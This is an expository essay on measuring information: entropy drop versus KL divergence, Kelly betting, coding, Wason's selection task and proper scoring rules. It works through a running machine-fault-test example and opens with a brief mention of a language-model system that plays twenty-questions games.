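Choudhury and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to play such games. The model lists people who fit the answers so far and proposes questions, and the system asks the question with the largest estimated gain. The models often listed people whom earlier answers had ruled out, so the system filters the list before estimating the gain. Across the models and subjects tested, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model directly for its next question.

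Picking the best question at each step can still be a poor plan. In the two-coin example, a guesser who looks one step ahead sees no value in uncovering either coin, and would prefer even a very weak hint about whether they match. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) addresses this problem by training a neural network to choose experiments that maximize the total expected gain over the sequence. By the chain rule, that total is the sum of the expected gains at each step.

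### Shorter codes

A gain of 0.358 bits also has a meaning outside forecasting, in data storage. Suppose a factory wants to store the condition of a long series of machines in as few binary digits as possible. One digit per machine is enough, but since most machines are sound, the factory can use fewer by grouping them in pairs. It could write 0 for two sound machines, 10 and 110 for the two mixed cases, and 111 for two faulty ones. The average length is then 1.56 digits per pair, or 0.78 per machine.

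Shannon studied such savings from the statistical structure of messages. Coding longer groups brings the average as close as we like to the entropy, 0.722 digits per machine, but never below it. For a reader to decode the digits without ambiguity, the codeword lengths ℓ(x) must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1. We can therefore treat each 2^(−ℓ(x)) as a reported probability, whose log-loss is exactly the length ℓ(x). Since the expected log-loss of such reports is at least the entropy, the average length is too.

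Now suppose the writer and the reader of the file both have the test results. They can use one code for machines that tested positive and another for those that tested negative, and the limit falls to 0.364 digits per machine. For 10,000 machines, the shortest file shrinks from about 7,220 digits to about 3,640, and the information gain is the reduction per machine.

### Faster growth of wealth

John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, wanted to give Shannon's rate of transmission a meaning that did not involve codes. Some engineers were already designing radar detectors to maximise this rate, although nobody was encoding anything. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) called this practice unjustified "without further analysis". He analysed a gambler who receives tips over a noisy private wire and can still bet at the original odds.

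The fault test can play the part of the wire. A bookmaker who knows only that one machine in five is faulty takes bets on each machine before anyone opens it up. Fair odds return 5 dollars for each dollar on "faulty" and 1.25 dollars for each dollar on "sound". The engineer sees the test result first, then divides all their capital between the two answers in proportion to the posterior probabilities. After a positive result, 9/13 goes on "faulty" and 4/13 on "sound". If the machine is faulty, the capital grows by a factor of 5 × 9/13, or 3.46. The other cases work in the same way:

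| Condition and result | Probability | Capital multiplied by | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive | 0.18 | 3.462 | 1.791 |
| Sound, positive | 0.08 | 0.385 | −1.379 |
| Faulty, negative | 0.02 | 0.135 | −2.888 |
| Sound, negative | 0.72 | 1.216 | 0.282 |
| Average | | | 0.358 |

Each bet multiplies the capital by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add, and over a long series their average determines how fast the capital grows. Here that average equals the information gain, so the capital grows by a factor of 2^0.358 per bet, or about 28%, and doubles roughly every 2.8 bets. Without the test, the engineer would stake 0.2 on "faulty" and 0.8 on "sound" and get exactly the same capital back each time.

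To see why the two quantities match, let a(x|y) be the fraction that a bettor stakes on answer x after result y. Fair odds pay 1/P(x), so the growth rate is

Σ P(x,y) log₂ [a(x|y)/P(x)] = H(X) − expected log-loss of the stakes

where we score the stakes as if they were forecasts. The best stakes are therefore the posterior probabilities, and the highest growth rate is H(X) − H(X|Y). The colleague who ignores the base rate and stakes 0.9 on whichever answer the test favours grows by 0.253 bits per bet, or about 19%. The shortfall of 0.105 bits is exactly the colleague's excess log-loss.

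The odds need not be fair. Suppose the bookmaker wrongly thinks half the machines are faulty and pays 2 dollars on either answer. An engineer without the test can exploit this mistake, and their money grows by 0.278 bits per bet. With the test the rate is 0.636 bits, so the test still adds 0.358. Kelly proved that the test adds the same amount at any odds where the bookmaker takes no cut. With a cut, the best strategy may leave some money unbet, and the link to information is less direct.

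A bettor could raise the expected return by staking everything on the answer that the test favours. That multiplies the capital by 1.8 per bet on average, but the test is wrong one time in ten, and the first error loses everything. Kelly showed that, with probability one, a bettor who stakes in proportion to the posterior will eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed rule, and stay ahead.

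This argument depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him bet what he wins. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. With the fault test and fair odds, he would make an average profit of 80 cents per bet, a calculation that involves no logarithm.

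## How much a single observation teaches

The information gain of 0.358 bits is an average over two results that change the entropy in opposite directions. A negative result lowers the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.027 and the entropy from 0.722 bits to 0.179. A positive result raises the probability to 0.692, which is closer to one half than 0.2 was, so the entropy rises to 0.890 bits. The engineer is then less certain than before, even though the test is good and its result is relevant.

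Even a more accurate test could raise the entropy. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 4, so a positive result that is sixteen times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one would move the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.8, which has the same entropy. Any weaker positive result would raise the entropy, because it would leave the probability between those two values.

The average information gain is enough for planning an experiment, but people also have to judge individual results that have already come in. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the examples of a news outlet choosing its headline and a journal editor deciding whether to publish a paper.

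### Entropy drop and belief change

There are two obvious ways to measure the effect of one result. The entropy drop is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. The belief change is the KL divergence D(posterior||prior). For the fault test, with each figure rounded separately, they are:

| Test result | Probability | Entropy drop | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.26 | −0.169 | 0.816 |
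| Negative | 0.74 | 0.543 | 0.197 |
| Average | | 0.358 | 0.358 |

The two measures have the same average but rank the engineer's two results differently. Measured by entropy drop, the negative result was useful and the positive one was harmful, because it left the engineer more uncertain. Measured by belief change, both were useful, and the engineer learned about four times as much from the positive one.

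The averages agree because the information gain is also the average KL divergence between posterior and prior. For a single result, write q for the prior probability of a fault and p for the posterior. Then

Belief change = entropy drop + (p − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/q]

With q = 0.2, the logarithm is 2, so the last term is 0.985 bits after a positive result and −0.346 bits after a negative one.

The last term is zero if the prior is one half. More generally, the two measures agree for every result when the prior gives all answers equal probability. Entropy is then at its maximum, so no evidence can raise it.

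This special case may help to explain a mistake in *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025), which sets the change in entropy equal to minus the belief change and concludes that the posterior "always contains less uncertainty than the prior". A positive fault test is a counterexample.

Gureckis admits in *A Note About Negative Information* that he made a similar mistake when he told a colleague on Twitter that information gain can't be negative. A table in one of his own published papers showed a negative value. He blames the terminology. In information theory, "information gain" means the average drop in entropy, while cognitive scientists often use it for the drop from one observation. Lindley had recognized the difference in 1956, when he wrote that a surprising value may leave us less sure than we were before the experiment.

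Gureckis adds that entropy is guaranteed not to rise on average only if we calculate the average with the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose the engineer still believes that one machine in five is faulty, but in a bad batch nine in ten are. The test is then positive 82% of the time, and the engineer's entropy rises by an average of 0.041 bits per machine, even though the forecasts become much more accurate.

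### News that unseats a favourite

Many users of information theory take for granted that the more information we acquire, the better our epistemic position, other things being equal. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, use this principle to argue against entropy drop. They imagine an experiment that bears on five rival hypotheses, where the leading hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each. The table compares some possible outcomes.

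| Outcome | New probabilities | Entropy drop | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader strengthened | 0.9, then 0.025 each | 1.102 | 0.326 |
| Nothing changes | 0.6, then 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Leader swaps with a rival | 0.1, 0.6, then 0.1 each | 0 | 1.292 |
| All five equal | 0.2 each | −0.551 | 0.483 |

Roche and Shogenji object to measuring the value of a finding by entropy drop. By that measure, a result that destroyed the case for the leading hypothesis would be worth less than one that changed nothing, and they argue that no sensible journal editor would rank the two papers that way. The measure does just as badly when a result swaps the probabilities of the leading hypothesis and a rival. Scientists would have a new leading hypothesis, yet the entropy drop would be zero, because entropy depends only on how uneven the probabilities are, not on which hypothesis has which.

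They make the same objection to a measure that is computed for one hypothesis at a time, the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior probability to its prior. When all five hypotheses become equally probable, this measure is −1.585 bits for the one that was previously most probable, so a finding about that hypothesis again counts as negative information.

The editor example is convincing about the outcomes it compares, but it helps less in ranking findings that all change the probabilities. Measured by belief change, the result that makes the hypotheses equally probable ranks above the one that raises the leading hypothesis to 0.9, and an editor could reasonably disagree. Roche and Shogenji need a reason to use this particular formula for that ranking.

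Their reason is that belief change measures how much worse the old forecast looks in hindsight. Before the experiment, the old forecast had an expected log-loss of 1.771 bits. Suppose the five hypotheses then become equally probable. Someone who ignored the news and went on reporting 0.6 for the former leader would now have an expected loss of

0.2 × 0.737 + 0.8 × 3.322 = 2.805 bits

The update reduces the forecast's expected loss by 0.483 bits, to 2.322 bits, and this reduction is the belief change. In the swap, the update reduces the expected loss by 1.292 bits, from 3.063 to 1.771.

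This is the identity that gave the extra loss from ignoring the base rate, with the prior in place of the bad report. It shows that updating by Bayes' rule always lowers the expected loss if we judge both forecasts by the new probabilities. To calculate the drop in entropy, we instead judge the old forecast by the old probabilities and the new forecast by the new ones.

The hindsight reading also gives a reason to use KL divergence rather than another formula. If belief change were only a distance between two sets of probabilities, many other formulas could measure it, such as the sum of the absolute changes or the sum of their squares. These can rank findings differently. Raising the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.6 is a bigger absolute change than raising it from 0.01 to 0.05, but its KL divergence is smaller, at 0.029 bits against 0.060. Roche and Shogenji call this problem measure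 sensitivity.

KL divergence is an unusual measure of distance. Its value can change when the two distributions swap places, and some terms in its sum can be negative. For example, when the probability of one answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its term subtracts 0.4 bits from the total. This makes sense if the total is the expected loss saved by switching to the new forecast, because the new forecast would do worse than the old one if that answer were true. This explanation holds only if log-loss is the right penalty. With a different strictly proper scoring rule, the same reasoning gives a different measure.

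### The card-selection dispute

Psychologists had argued over the same point in the 1990s, when they debated a reasoning puzzle by Peter Wason. *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason* (Vindrola and Crupi, 2022) describes the standard version. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and know that every card pairs a letter on one face with a number on the reverse. They must say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

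In Wason's experiments, almost everyone chose the A and most also chose the 2. Few chose the 7, and almost nobody chose the K. Wason thought this showed biased reasoning, because a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule, while nothing behind the 2 could.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) replied that people were choosing their evidence well. They treated each card as an experiment and calculated how much turning it over would, on average, reduce uncertainty about whether the rule holds or the letters and numbers are unrelated.

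A simplified version shows how this can favour the 2. Imagine that the cards come from a large deck in which one card in ten has a vowel and one in five has an even number, and that the two hypotheses start out equally probable. If the rule holds without exception, all the vowels are on cards with even numbers, so the 2 has a vowel behind it with probability 0.5. If letters and numbers are unrelated, the probability is only 0.1. The 7 has a consonant behind it for certain if the rule holds, and with probability 0.9 if it does not, so turning it over will probably reveal very little. The expected information gains are:

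| Card | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| A | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.147 |
| 7 | 0.052 |
| K | 0.011 |

This order matches the cards' popularity, but it depends on the deck. If a fifth of the cards have vowels and half have even numbers, the expected gain is 0.108 bits for the 7 and only 0.035 bits for the 2.

In *Rationality in the Selection Task*, Evans and Over (1996) objected to using uncertainty reduction. According to Roche and Shogenji, they used a case much like the one with five hypotheses to show that a valuable observation can increase uncertainty. This can also happen in the card task, when someone who is 80% sure of the rule turns over the 2 in the first deck and finds a consonant. Their confidence falls to 69% and their entropy rises by 0.17 bits, yet it would be odd to say that they had lost information by looking.

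In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task*, Oaksford and Chater (1996) replaced entropy drop with belief change, an equivalent measure that they argued met this concern. Their predictions about which cards to choose stayed the same, because the two measures have the same average for every card. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, as Vindrola and Crupi say earlier Bayesian analyses typically assumed, the measures also agree for each result a card might reveal.

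The change of measure therefore answered the objection about what counts as learning, but it could not settle whether people choose the cards rationally. *Optimal data selection*, a later paper that fits several models to the experimental results, argues that the most common choices are rational by the Bayesian standard. Vindrola and Crupi disagree. They judge each choice by how much it would improve the accuracy of a person's probabilities, and find that the choices look rational only under further, debatable assumptions. One is that the question concerns a large deck, whereas Wason asked about the four cards on the table.

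### Three conditions on a measure of information

Frankel and Kamenica, approaching the problem from economics, call a measure of information valid if there is some decision for which it gives the value of a piece of news. That value is the difference in expected payoff between the action that is best after the news and the action that seemed best before it, with both payoffs calculated using the probabilities after the news. This extends the hindsight comparison from forecasts to any decision.

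They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- Null-information: news that leaves the probabilities unchanged contains no information.
- Positivity: no piece of news contains a negative amount of information.
- Order-invariance: for any two sources of news, the expected total is the same whichever one comes first.

Entropy drop satisfies Null-information and Order-invariance, but the positive fault test shows that it fails Positivity. So no decision has entropy drop as the hindsight value of every result. Belief change satisfies all three conditions. It is the hindsight value, for example, when the decision is which probabilities to report and the penalty is log-loss.

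Order-invariance is the least obvious condition. An engineer can run a fault test on a machine and then take it apart to inspect it, or inspect it first and run the test afterwards. Measured by belief change, the test contributes an expected 0.358 bits in the first case and the inspection another 0.364, for a total of 0.722. In the second case, the inspection contributes all 0.722 bits and the test adds nothing.

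If we measure information by the absolute change in the probability of a fault, the expected total depends on the order of the observations. It is 0.406 when the test comes first and 0.320 when the inspection comes first. Testing first gives a higher total because the test sometimes moves the probability the wrong way and the inspection then moves it back. With squared changes, the expected total is 0.160 in either order.

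Frankel and Kamenica prove that no distance metric satisfies Order-invariance, and the fault test shows why. A metric must obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Testing before inspecting can therefore give the same expected total as inspecting straight away only if the detour through the test result adds no length on any path that might occur.

A faulty machine may test negative, in which case the engineer's probability of a fault falls from 0.2 to 0.027 and then rises to 1 after the inspection. The distance from 0.2 to 1 must therefore equal the distance from 0.2 to 0.027 plus the distance from 0.027 to 1. An engineer could also start at 0.027, move to 0.2 after a positive result, and then to 1. By the same reasoning, the distance from 0.027 to 1 must equal the distance from 0.027 to 0.2 plus the distance from 0.2 to 1. Both equations can hold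 only if the distance between 0.027 and 0.2 is zero, but in a metric the distance between two different points is always positive.

Frankel and Kamenica show that payment schemes based on valid measures are the only ones that never reward informants for waiting to reveal what they know. If a client paid by the absolute change in probability, an inspector who already knew both the test result and the full answer would earn more on average by revealing the test result first and then the answer.

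Frankel and Kamenica's theorem applies to any measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and never rises on average when evidence arrives. Each such measure has a matching measure of information, whose expected value always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. KL divergence matches entropy, and squared distance matches a measure of variance. An investigator may choose either pair, but can't expect the averages to agree when combining entropy with squared distance.

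Some valid measures are very different from both pairs. Suppose a workshop repairs a machine whenever a fault is more probable than not. News that raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 has considerable value because it changes the decision, while news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9 has none.

The match between entropy and KL divergence can be shown on a graph of entropy against the probability of a fault. The belief change is the vertical gap, at the posterior, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the prior, 0.2. At a posterior of 0.692, the tangent has a height of 1.707 bits and the curve 0.890, so the gap is 0.816 bits, allowing for rounding. The tangent's height is the expected loss, judged by the posterior, of someone who still reports 0.2. This kind of gap is called a Bregman divergence, and Frankel and Kamenica show that every matching pair has this form. The gap is never negative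 because the curve bends downwards and so never rises above its tangent.

### Is rising uncertainty a loss?

A defender of entropy drop could say that this argument dismisses a real setback. Before the test, the engineer expected to lose 0.722 bits on this machine. After a positive result, the engineer expects to lose 0.890 bits and will probably need more tests to reach a confident verdict. If the aim of inquiry is to settle questions, the engineer is now further from doing so.

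The engineer's expected loss on this machine has risen from 0.722 bits to 0.890, but the test did not cause the increase. Out of 10,000 machines, about 2,600 would test positive. An engineer who never ran the test and always reported 0.2 would lose an average of 1.707 bits on each of those machines and 0.376 on each of the others, or 0.722 overall. The machines that test positive were therefore harder to forecast all along, and the 0.722 averages them with easier ones. A positive result shows that this machine is in the harder group, and it cuts the average loss on that group from 1.707 bits to 0.890.

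For the same reason, an engineer who cares about log-loss should not want to forget a positive result. Going back to a report of 0.2 would restore the old feeling of confidence, but the engineer would now expect it to add 0.816 bits to the log-loss.

This answer depends on judging both forecasts by the new probabilities. Judged by the old ones, the new forecast of 0.692 has an expected loss of 1.467 bits, 0.745 more than the old forecast. That excess is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, D(prior||posterior), which Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, uses to define how surprising data are to an observer. Baldi considered the difference in entropy but rejected it because it can be negative.

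One of Baldi's examples is television static. Each frame takes many bits to describe exactly because its dots are random. The first frames surprise a viewer who was expecting a programme, but once the viewer expects static, further frames hardly change their beliefs and so are hardly surprising.

Baldi's direction has drawbacks as a measure of learning, though. It averages 0.454 bits for the fault test, which is more than the information gain, and it is infinite whenever evidence rules out an answer that previously had some probability. The new probabilities are also a better standard than the old ones, because they reflect the test result as well as everything the old ones were based on.

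That last argument holds only if the engineer has updated correctly. Any set of probabilities gives the lowest expected log-loss when the expectation is computed from those same probabilities, even if someone reached them by mistake. A person who starts at 0.2 and wrongly jumps to 0.9 after the same positive result has a KL divergence from the prior of 1.65 bits, about twice the engineer's. Belief change measures learning only when it is a sound response to the evidence. Even then, the evidence may be misleading, and only the log-score gain, which requires knowing the truth, shows whether the forecast improved.

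Entropy drop has one advantage over belief change, which is that it adds up exactly over any sequence of results. If a machine tests positive twice, the entropy drops are −0.169 and 0.617 bits, and their sum is the total fall from 0.722 bits to 0.274. The belief changes are 0.816 and 0.312 bits, which total 1.128, but someone who heard both results at once would have a belief change of 1.954. If a positive is followed by a negative, the engineer's probability returns to 0.2, even though the belief changes total 1.561 bits.

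Frankel and Kamenica point out that if the total information from a series of observations had to be independent of their order in every case, and not just on average, the only valid measure would be one that is always zero.

Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, agree that, at the time of an observation, the information gained is the change in belief, and that Lindley's entropy difference is only a difference in uncertainty. But whenever new evidence arrives, they use the latest posterior to recalculate the expected reduction in log-loss from earlier results, so that the information gains again add exactly.

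After two positives, the first result's contribution rises from 0.816 bits to 1.642, and the second adds 0.312, for a total of 1.954. After a positive and then a negative, the first result contributes −0.745 bits and the second 0.745, so they cancel. The drawback of making contributions add exactly is that a result's contribution can become negative. Here that happens because later evidence has undone the change that the first result caused.

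### Continuous quantities

Entropy drop has a further problem for continuous quantities such as length or temperature. These have infinitely many possible values, so statisticians describe them with a probability density f(x) and usually define their entropy as −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx. If all values in a range of width w are equally probable, the entropy is log₂ w.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 4 cm, and a buyer considers all edge lengths in that range equally probable. The differential entropy is 2 bits if the buyer measures in centimetres but −4.64 bits in metres. The average loss of a forecaster who picks from a list of answers is never negative, so this entropy can't be such a loss. Duersch and Catanach note that it isn't the limit of ordinary entropies either. Rounding the edge to the nearest millimetre leaves about 40 possible answers and an entropy of about 5.3 bits.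 Rounding to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre gives about 15.3 bits, and the entropy grows without limit as the rounding becomes finer.

A change of units does not affect the entropy drop, because it shifts the entropy by the same amount before and after the evidence. Switching to a scale that is not proportional to the old one does affect it. Suppose the buyer learns only that the edge is longer than 2 cm. The range of possible lengths is half as wide as before, so the entropy of the edge falls by 1 bit. But the buyer could equally well describe the cube by the area of a face or by its volume, and the entropy drops are then different:

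| Measure and scale | Edge above 2 cm | Edge below 2 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy drop, edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy drop, face area | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy drop, volume | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Belief change, any scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The volume can be anything up to 64 cubic centimetres, but every cube with an edge below 2 cm has a volume below 8. The buyer's prior therefore puts half of its probability in the bottom eighth of the volume scale. Learning that the edge is longer than 2 cm spreads all the probability between 8 and 64, so uncertainty about the volume rises while uncertainty about the edge falls. The buyer has learned the same thing whether the cube is described by its edge or its volume, because anyone who knows the edge can calculate the volume.

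The general rule for a new scale g(x) is

Entropy of g(X) = entropy of X + average of log₂ |g′(X)|

where g′ is the slope of g. A change of units has a constant slope, so the extra term is the same for prior and posterior and cancels. For the area of a face, g(x) = x² and the slope is 2x, which is greater for longer edges. Learning that the edge is longer than 2 cm raises the average of log₂ 2x by exactly 1 bit, cancelling the 1-bit fall in the entropy of the edge. For the volume the extra term rises by 2 bits.

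Belief change avoids the problem because it depends only on the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density. Converting to another scale multiplies both densities at each point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, as Gopalan (2015) proves in *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling*. For the cube, the news doubles the density of every edge length that is still possible, so the belief change is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, on every scale.

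Gopalan notes that Lindley knew in 1956 that his measure for a single result depends on the scale used, while its average over all possible results does not. If one buyer describes cubes by edge length and another by volume, they would therefore agree on how much they can expect to learn from a measurement. After seeing the result, they could still disagree about whether it had made them more or less certain.

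## Arguments for and against the logarithm

Log-loss is one of many penalties that encourage honest forecasts. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed another for weather forecasts, based on squared errors. The Brier score is the sum, over all answers in the partition, of the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If the engineer reports a 0.692 probability of a fault, the score is 0.308² + 0.308² ≈ 0.189 when the machine is faulty and 0.692² + 0.692² ≈ 0.959 when it is sound.

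Under this score too, the engineer minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the posterior. But that minimum is not Shannon's entropy, and evidence does not lower it by Shannon's information gain, so anyone who measures learning in bits needs a reason to prefer the logarithm.

### An entropy for every proper score

With two answers, we can build a strictly proper score from any smooth curve H(p) that bends downwards all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. Draw the tangent to the curve at the forecaster's report q. Its height at p = 1 is the penalty if the machine is faulty, and its height at p = 0 is the penalty if the machine is sound:

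Penalty if faulty = H(q) + (1 − q) H′(q)

Penalty if sound = H(q) − q H′(q)

If the probability of a fault is p and the reported probability is q, the expected penalty is H(q) + (p − q) H′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to H at q. The tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at q, so the lowest expected penalty is H(p), and only a report of p achieves it.

The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected penalty plotted against p is a straight line. The best achievable penalty at each p is the lowest of these lines, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines never bends upwards. John McCarthy found this correspondence in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version for any finite number of answers.

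Shannon's entropy generates log-loss. At a reported probability of 0.2, the entropy curve has a height of 0.722 and a slope of 2, so its tangent reaches 2.322 at p = 1 and 0.322 at p = 0. These values equal −log₂ 0.2 and −log₂ 0.8. The curve 2p(1 − p) generates the Brier score. At 0.2 it has a height of 0.32 and a slope of 1.2, so its tangent reaches 1.28 at p = 1 and 0.08 at p = 0, which equal 2 × 0.8² and 2 × 0.2². For partitions with more than two outcomes, the Brier entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)². The table applies both scores to the fault test.

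| | Log-loss, in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the test | 0.722 | 0.320 |
| Entropy after a positive result | 0.890 | 0.426 |
| Entropy after a negative result | 0.179 | 0.053 |
| Average entropy after the test | 0.364 | 0.150 |
| Expected gain | 0.358 | 0.170 |

Under either score, the expected gain is never negative and is zero only when the evidence is irrelevant, so these properties do not favour Shannon's measure.

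The choice of score can change which experiment looks best. Log-loss ranks the fault test above another test that catches only 60% of faults but never raises a false alarm, while the Brier score ranks the other test higher, by 0.175 to 0.170.

Log-loss gives more credit than the Brier score for lowering a probability that is already small. After a negative result, the probability of a fault is 0.027 with the fault test and 0.091 with the rival. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted mixture of simple decisions, in each of which acting is worthwhile if the probability exceeds some threshold t. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while log-loss gives it a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)]. Under log-loss, a decision with a threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%.

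The choice of score can also affect which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. But the true posterior ranks first in the long run under every strictly proper score.

### The argument from locality

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability given to the true answer. Log-loss is local, but the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the false answers.

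The argument for the logarithm starts from the premises that a score should be strictly proper, be local, and work for questions with three or more answers. Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966) that log-loss is the only smooth penalty that meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of base. They were studying tests in which students give a probability to each possible answer.

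A scoring rule needs to be proper as well as local. A penalty of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, is local, but an engineer who believed that a fault had probability 0.692 would minimise the expected penalty by reporting a probability of 1 rather than 0.692.

To derive the theorem, let f(p) be the penalty for giving probability p to the true answer, with f(1) = 0. Three answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Starting from an honest report, the forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability ε from the second answer to the first. The expected penalty changes by approximately

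ε × [p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂)]

If the expression in brackets were not zero, a small change to the reported probabilities would lower the expected penalty, so honest reporting would not minimize it. Therefore p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂) for any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. If two probabilities add up to 1 or more, such as 0.7 and 0.6, we can compare each with a smaller one, such as 0.1. So p f′(p) equals the same constant, −c, for every p. Then f′(p) = −c/p, and since f(1) = 0, f(p) = −c ln p. Setting c = 1/ln 2 gives the loss in bits.

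With only two answers, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, so the condition only links each probability to its complement:

p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p)

The Brier penalty, 2(1 − p)², satisfies this condition, since both sides equal −4p(1 − p). Every score is local on a yes-or-no question, because the probability of the true answer determines the probability of the false one. Locality therefore gives the engineer no reason to prefer log-loss when the only question is whether the machine is faulty.

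The derivation assumes that f has a slope, but McCutcheon proved that this assumption is unnecessary. With three or more answers, any strictly decreasing penalty that makes the score strictly proper must have a slope at every p between 0 and 1. His proof compares small, finite shifts of probability and shows that the fall in f over a very short interval at x is close to z/x times its fall over an equally short interval at z. A jump or corner at one point would therefore require one at every other point, and a decreasing function cannot have them everywhere.

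With two possible answers, the penalty can jump as p, the probability given to the correct answer, changes. McCutcheon's example takes the squared error, (1 − p)², and adds 3 if p is below one third and 1 if p is between one third and two thirds. Only an honest report still minimizes the expected penalty.

### Should a score be local?

McCutcheon defends locality with an example involving a coin and a die, both of uncertain bias. Someone tosses the coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. The possible outcomes are heads, tails followed by a six, and tails followed by some other number. Amy assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice assigns them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks the chance is one half.

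The coin lands heads. Amy and Beatrice both have a log-loss of 0.515 bits, but Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's is worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Someone who gave a six its usual chance of one in six would score 0.155, which is worse still. For a given probability on the true answer, the Brier score is best when the rest is spread evenly over the false answers, whatever reasons the forecaster had for spreading it unevenly.

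McCutcheon also argues that accuracy should agree with confirmation. An outcome supports one probabilistic theory over another if the first gave it a higher probability, and a score that is not local can reverse this order. Suppose that two mechanics diagnose a broken machine. One gives probability 0.5 to the motor, 0.5 to the pump and 0 to the valve, and the other gives 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The fault turns out to be in the motor, to which the first mechanic gave a higher probability. The first mechanic has the lower log-loss, 1 bit against 1.152, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.454 against 0.5.

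A manager who initially trusted the mechanics equally and treated their forecasts as rival hypotheses would now give the first a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.526. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that only log-loss is consistent with this way of updating experts' weights. He adds that students would probably find it unfair to get a lower mark than someone who had put less probability on the right answer.

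The philosopher James M. Joyce defended the principle that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, their average should be more accurate than either. This conflicts with locality. Amy's forecast and its mirror image (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are equally inaccurate when the coin lands heads, and their average is Beatrice's forecast. Joyce reasoned that a random change in someone's beliefs, as likely to move them away from the truth as towards it, should do harm on average.

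McCutcheon accepts this for changes in the probability of the true answer. If that probability is 0.1, moving it to 0.09 or 0.11 at random raises the expected log-loss. But he replies that moving probability from one false answer to another goes neither towards the truth nor away from it. Someone who thinks that the probability on each false answer creates a separate error, and that this error grows faster than the probability, can still agree with Joyce. Joyce later treated the principle as optional.

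Gneiting and Raftery give another reason to doubt the locality premise, which is that meteorologists often want a score to give credit for near misses. Locality has weaker forms when the unknown quantity is continuous. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the Hyvärinen score, which uses the slope and curvature of the log density at the true value. It is strictly proper and has its own entropy. Suppose someone measures a length repeatedly with equally precise instruments, and the prior and the errors are both normally distributed. The gain from each successive measurement shrinks under log-loss but stays the same under the Hyvärinen score.

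### The argument from data processing

Jiao and colleagues derive the logarithm without assuming locality. For any penalty, they define the benefit of evidence as the amount by which it reduces the lowest achievable expected penalty. Their one requirement, the Data Processing Axiom, is that this benefit should not rise if we redescribe the unknown answer while keeping everything about it that is related to the evidence.

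For example, suppose half of all faults are in the motor and half are in the pump, and the fault test responds to both the same way. We could list three answers, "motor", "pump" and "sound", or merge the first two into "faulty". Merging them loses nothing we could learn from the test, because no result changes the relative odds of motor and pump.

The information gain is 0.358 bits with either list. The longer list adds 0.2 bits to both the entropy before the test and the average entropy after it, so the additions cancel. But merging the two faults, as the shorter list does, raises the expected gain in Brier score from 0.128 to 0.170, which breaks the axiom. If the list divided faults among very many equally common types that the test could not tell apart, the Brier gain would fall towards 0.085.

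Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more answers, the benefit must be a constant multiple of the mutual information. Their proof starts from the fact that the benefit under any penalty is the expected fall in that penalty's entropy, which is a concave function. Swapping the names of the answers loses no information, so the entropy must treat all answers alike, apart from terms that cancel in the average.

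The next step concerns two answers with total probability λ, of which the first has a share t. If the evidence can change λ but not t, merging the two answers must leave the benefit unchanged. The entropy must therefore have the form λU(t) + E(λ), where the functions U and E may depend on the probabilities of any answers beyond the first three. The same must hold for any other pair of answers. Setting the resulting expressions equal gives a functional equation, and its solutions lead to Shannon's entropy.

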